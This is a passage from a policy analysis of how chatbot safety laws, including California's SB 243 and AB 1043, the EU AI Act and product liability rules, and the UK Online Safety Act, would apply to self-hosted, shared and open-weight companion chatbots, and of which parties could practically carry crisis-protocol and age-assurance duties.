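- A chat program such as SillyTavern runs on the user's computer and keeps the characters and conversations there, but sends each message to a company that rents out the model.

The table shows who would most likely owe the duties or be liable.

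| Arrangement | California's SB 243 | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | Possibly the chat program's maker | Nobody | Nobody | Any commercial supplier of the software |
| Service C | The owner, on a literal reading | Probably nobody | The owner, if it has a covered feature | Any commercial supplier of the software |
| School or clinic server | The school or clinic, if the chatbot counts as a companion | The school or clinic, at most as a host | Often nobody, because of exemptions | The firm that sold the system |
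| Company selling access | The company | The company, if it is an intermediary | The company, if it has a covered feature | The company |
| Local program, rented model | Unclear | The model company, if it is an intermediary | The model company, if it has a covered feature | Whichever firm supplied the defective part |

California's SB 243 is the hardest to apply because it covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user but doesn't define "user" or "available". Read literally, the law makes Service C's owner an operator if the model can sustain a relationship with the friends. The owner would have to publish a crisis protocol on a website, warn the friends that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and report to the state every year. The state is unlikely to pursue an owner who didn't do this, but an injured friend could still sue.

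A person who runs a model alone does not clearly make it available to a user. The maker of the chat program might count as the operator instead, since the program lets people talk to companion chatbots. But SB 243 is written for operators who stay in contact with their users. For example, it requires them to count crisis referrals. The maker of an offline program could count referrals only if every copy sent data back, which would defeat one of the main reasons for running a model offline.

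A clinic's appointment bot would probably fall within SB 243's exclusion for business operations, but a general model that pupils can talk to about anything would not. Adam's Law excludes some chatbots at universities and colleges, but that exclusion does not cover secondary schools.

The Digital Services Act covers services normally provided for remuneration, so a home server for friends is probably outside it. The UK's Online Safety Act has no such condition. It defines the provider of a user-to-user service as the individual or organisation that controls who can use it. If Service C's software let the friends read one another's conversations, its owner could be the provider of a regulated service with six users. The Act exempts businesses' internal tools and many services run by schools and public bodies.

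UK ministers' new power over chatbots applies only to internet services, so the regulations planned for 2027 could cover Service C but not a model that someone runs offline.

Product liability depends on who supplied the software and whether they did so commercially. If Service B, the companion app with 12 staff, stopped renting its model from a large company and downloaded a free one, its own duties would stay the same. But an injured user in the EU could lose the right to claim against the large company. Friends or pupils who were harmed could still sue Service C's owner or the school for negligence, if national law allowed it.

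### Downloads, tokens and users

A user count means little for most of these arrangements. A model on a person's own computer always has one user. A school's count is roughly the number of pupils with access, which the school already knows. Where a local program connects to a rented model, the program's maker may know the number of installations and the model company the number of accounts. But the number of accounts can differ greatly from the number of users, because one person can have accounts with several model companies and an app with thousands of users can run on a single account.

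Downloads are an even worse measure. Hugging Face, the best-known download site for models, counts requests for particular files, not people. A developer's automated tests can download the same model hundreds of times, and a student may try four versions and keep none. Service B could serve 2 million people from a single download. The count also misses copies that people pass on through file-sharing. When Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed one billion downloads, the figure did not show how many people were using them.

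The best data on how people use open-weight models come from counting tokens rather than people. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users and developers to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52 per cent of open-weight use, and programming 15 to 20 per cent. Open-weight models' share of all role-play on OpenRouter rose from about 30 per cent in May 2025 to 58 per cent late in the year.

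These figures measure companionship only indirectly, because the role-play category also includes games, adult content and some creative writing. The labels come from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25 per cent of prompts and replies, from users who had agreed to share data for a discount.

Token counts can also exaggerate the number of people who role-play. A chat program usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, so long conversations use far more tokens. Suppose each exchange adds 200 tokens. Fifty unrelated questions would use 10,000 tokens, while a single conversation of fifty exchanges would use 255,000. One person in a long role-play could count as much as about 25 people who each asked fifty separate questions.

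The study also misses offline use, because it recorded only use that went through OpenRouter, whether from apps that sell access to a model or from local programs that rent one. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people most often self-host small models (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters), so the falling share of small models on OpenRouter may not mean that fewer people use them.

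Even if each home service is tiny, together they could account for many crises. At ChatGPT's crisis rate, a million people in groups the size of Service C would have about 1,500 crises a week, as many as Service B. No threshold based on the size of each service would cover any of those crises.

### Exemptions for free and open-source software

Three EU laws exempt some free and open-source software, meaning software that anyone may use, change and pass on. The exemptions depend mainly on whether someone supplies the software commercially, not on how many people use it.

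| EU law | What it exempts | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity | Charging a price, or using people's data for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially | A price, profitable support services, earning money through a linked platform, or similar use of people's data |
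| AI Act | Many open-source AI systems, and some documentation duties for open-source models | Payment, high-risk or prohibited uses, duties under Article 50, or systemic risk |

A hobbyist who publishes a companion model for free would normally be exempt under the first two laws. Charging €5 a month for extra characters would probably end both exemptions for that product, even with one customer. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit would not count as commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act.

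A large company that gives its model away is harder to classify. Under the Product Liability Directive, supply can be commercial even when it is free. A developer that publishes a model and also sells access to it, as Mistral AI does, looks more commercial than a university that publishes one for research. A company that builds a hobbyist's free model into a paid app does not inherit the hobbyist's exemption and is liable for the model's defects.

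The Cyber Resilience Act has an intermediate category, called stewards, for organisations such as foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but regulators cannot fine them. Legislators could create a similar category for a foundation that maintains a popular chat program and ask it to include a crisis notice in the program.

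An open-weight model is not always open-source. Meta's Llama licences require companies to seek separate permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model. The European Commission said in July 2025 guidelines that a licence that restricts use based on the number of users does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, so this threshold can disqualify Meta from it.

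#### The AI Act's disclosure rule and its user count

The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does little for chatbots because it does not remove duties under Article 50. That article requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design the system so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty and did not set a minimum size.

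The disclosure duty concerns a complete system, so it normally falls on whoever supplies the chat program rather than on the publisher of the model weights. A notice built into a program works the same way for one user or a million, and its maker does not have to see any conversations. A crisis notice could work the same way, although Article 50 of the AI Act does not require one. The Act's duties for users of AI systems do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and this exemption should cover most people who run a model at home.

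The Commission considers user numbers when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the EU AI Act. One factor is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. A model classified as posing systemic risk loses the open-source exemption, and its provider must assess risks and report serious incidents.

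These tests suit rented models better than downloaded ones. If 50,000 European firms ran the same model on their own servers, the model might have no registered business users. The Act's main presumption of systemic risk avoids this problem because it applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, regardless of who uses them later. But the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to how a companion chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

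### Exempting private use

An adult who runs a model alone would owe the duty to follow a crisis protocol to themselves. Enforcing it would mean inspecting home computers, and incident reporting would require people to report themselves. These are good reasons to exempt solitary use even if the danger to each user is high.

The friends who use Service C are in a different position because they depend on the owner's choices. The owner might have told the model to play a character who never breaks off a conversation, and one of the friends might be fifteen. Still, a duty to monitor the friends' messages could do more harm than good, since the owner would be reading the private thoughts of people they know. It would be more reasonable to expect the owner to display a helpline number.

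EU privacy law exempts purely personal or household activities, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover publishing personal data on the internet for an unlimited number of people. A chatbot law could define private use in a similar way, by exempting an owner who knows all the users personally, charges nothing and does not advertise. Under that rule, a hobbyist who ran a companion bot for 3,000 strangers in an online group would be an operator, even if the hobbyist had the same computer as Service C's owner and also earned no revenue.

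A limit of, say, 20 users would be easier to apply than a test of friendship. The owner gives out the passwords, so they could count users without tracking them. But a limit alone would let a company run thousands of separate servers with 20 customers each, so the ban on charging would still be needed.

A private-use exemption would not protect a child who downloads a model without an adult's knowledge. Legislators could try to protect that child by placing duties on the companies that supply the software.

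### Duties on model publishers, download sites and chat programs

| Who has the duty | Crisis protocol | Age assurance | Incident reports | Privacy | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, for private use | None | None | None | No monitoring | Simple if the exemption is clear |
| Model publishers | Testing before release | Little they can do | Warnings about known faults | No access to conversations | Good for companies, weak once copies spread |
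| Download sites | Checks on popular models | Possible at download | A public record of faults | Poor if visitors need ID | Good for large sites, weak for file-sharing |
| Makers of chat programs | A notice and a detector on the device | Can use a signal from the device | Only if the user sends one | Good if data stays on the device | Good for companies, weak for volunteers |
| Operating system providers | None | An age bracket set by the user or a parent | None | Shares only the bracket | Good for large companies, weak for open-source systems |

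#### Publishers

People who download a model can remove its safeguards. A duty on the publisher is still useful because many people will use the model without changing it, and the unaltered downloadable models that Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested were safer than the character platforms. A publisher could test how its model responds to suicidal users and publish the results with the weights. It would pay for the tests once, and every small operator that used the model could benefit.

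It is harder to decide who should test an altered version. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider under the AI Act only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most people who adapt a model for role-play use far less. A chatbot law could instead require whoever publishes an altered companion model to state what they changed and whether they tested how it responds to users in crisis. Volunteers could do this with little effort, though some would not comply.

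Publishers could respond to incident reports with warnings and better versions, but not by recalling old copies.

#### Download sites

California has already put a duty on download sites, though for disclosure rather than chatbot safety. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system must not knowingly supply one that lacks the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These disclosures concern images, video and audio, so a companion chatbot that only writes text would not need them. The state amended the Act again in September 2026 to "address evolving technology" (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

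The same approach would be harder for crisis protocols. A site can automatically check whether an image carries a label, but judging a model's response to a suicidal user takes long conversations and careful grading. The test for Singapore's regulator averaged 120 conversations for each chatbot. At that rate, a site with two million models would need 240 million conversations to test them all, but only 120,000 to test the thousand most popular. Despite their faults, download counts would be useful for choosing those thousand because the site would need only a rough ranking.

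The word "knowingly" could also weaken a crisis duty. A site operator that never tested its models would not know which were dangerous, so the law would have to require some testing as well as ban models that fail.

Checking visitors' ages on download sites would burden researchers and other adults who have no interest in companion chatbots, and would do little about copies that circulate elsewhere. The sites could more easily collect reports of dangerous responses and show them beside the model, where companies using it would see them.

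#### Chat programs

The chat program is a better place for a crisis protocol because it can examine a message without sending it anywhere. Its maker could include a small detector and a list of helplines by country, and could update the list without changing the model. If this cost $50,000 a year and the program had 500,000 users, the annual cost would be $0.10 per user.

The program could also let users report bad responses to its maker. But people in distress may not report them, and users who have died cannot, so the maker would learn of far fewer incidents than a company that can see its customers' conversations. Automatic reports would reveal more incidents but could expose a suicidal user's words to strangers.

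A size threshold would work badly for self-hosted models. If the duty applied only above 100,000 monthly users, the maker would need a way to count them, and an offline program would have to contact its maker just for that purpose. It would be simpler to require a notice and a local detector in every program that a company markets for companionship. A volunteer's program is different because anyone can copy it and delete the detector. Fining the volunteer would not stop the copies, and the risk of a fine might lead careful developers to withdraw their programs.

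### Age signals under California's AB 1043

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), devices will send apps an age signal, which could help a chat program recognise children even when the model runs offline. The main user or a parent enters an age during set-up, and apps learn only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) describes an amended version of the Act, with requirements that start on 1 January 2027 for new devices and apps and 1 July 2027 for existing ones.

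A local chat program could use the age signal to turn off romantic characters for under-18s without asking for an ID document. A developer who ignores the signal cannot claim not to know a user's age, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). It is less clear whether a developer has "received" a signal that never leaves the user's computer.

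The signal does not prove anyone's age, so a teenager who sets up their own computer can claim to be an adult. The Act also does not require a parent's permission for downloads. Utah, Texas and Louisiana have stricter laws that make app stores verify ages and get parental approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. But people can usually download model weights from a website without an app store.

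Child-safety groups accept these limits in exchange for a system that covers many apps at once. Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) called the signing of AB 1043 and a law on social media warnings "a very important win". The digital rights group EFF argues that sorting users by age endangers their speech, privacy and security. The signal reveals much less than an ID check, but it still shows badly run apps which of their users are children.

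#### The open-source exemption

Volunteers who maintain an operating system may have no company and no user accounts. After Linux developers and EFF raised concerns about AB 1043, its author, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, proposed changes in AB 1856, CyberInsider reported. AB 1856 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0 in August 2026 but had not reached the governor by the end of the month.

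AB 1856 would exclude from the definition of an operating system provider anyone who distributes an operating system or application that people may copy, change and pass on. Novaknown points out that Microsoft distributes a set of open-source Windows tools and Google oversees the open-source version of Android. Either could argue that this exempts the whole company. A court might reject that argument, but legislators could have prevented it by exempting particular products rather than the people who distribute them. The EU's test of commercial supply would also make it harder for a large company to gain an exemption by publishing one free tool.

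The exclusion covers operating system providers, so it would not clearly free the maker of an open-source chat program from a developer's duty to request a signal. But on an exempt version of Linux, the program might receive no signal. Treating every user as an adult would then let children avoid the protections by switching operating systems, while treating every user as a child would deny features to adults who chose that system.

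Legislators also dropped a plan to extend the duties to browsers and websites, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). EFF had objected that the plan would require every website to request and collect users' ages. Without it, a company that offers a companion chatbot only on a website may receive no age signal. Service C's owner would not receive one either if the friends used a browser, but probably knows how old they are.
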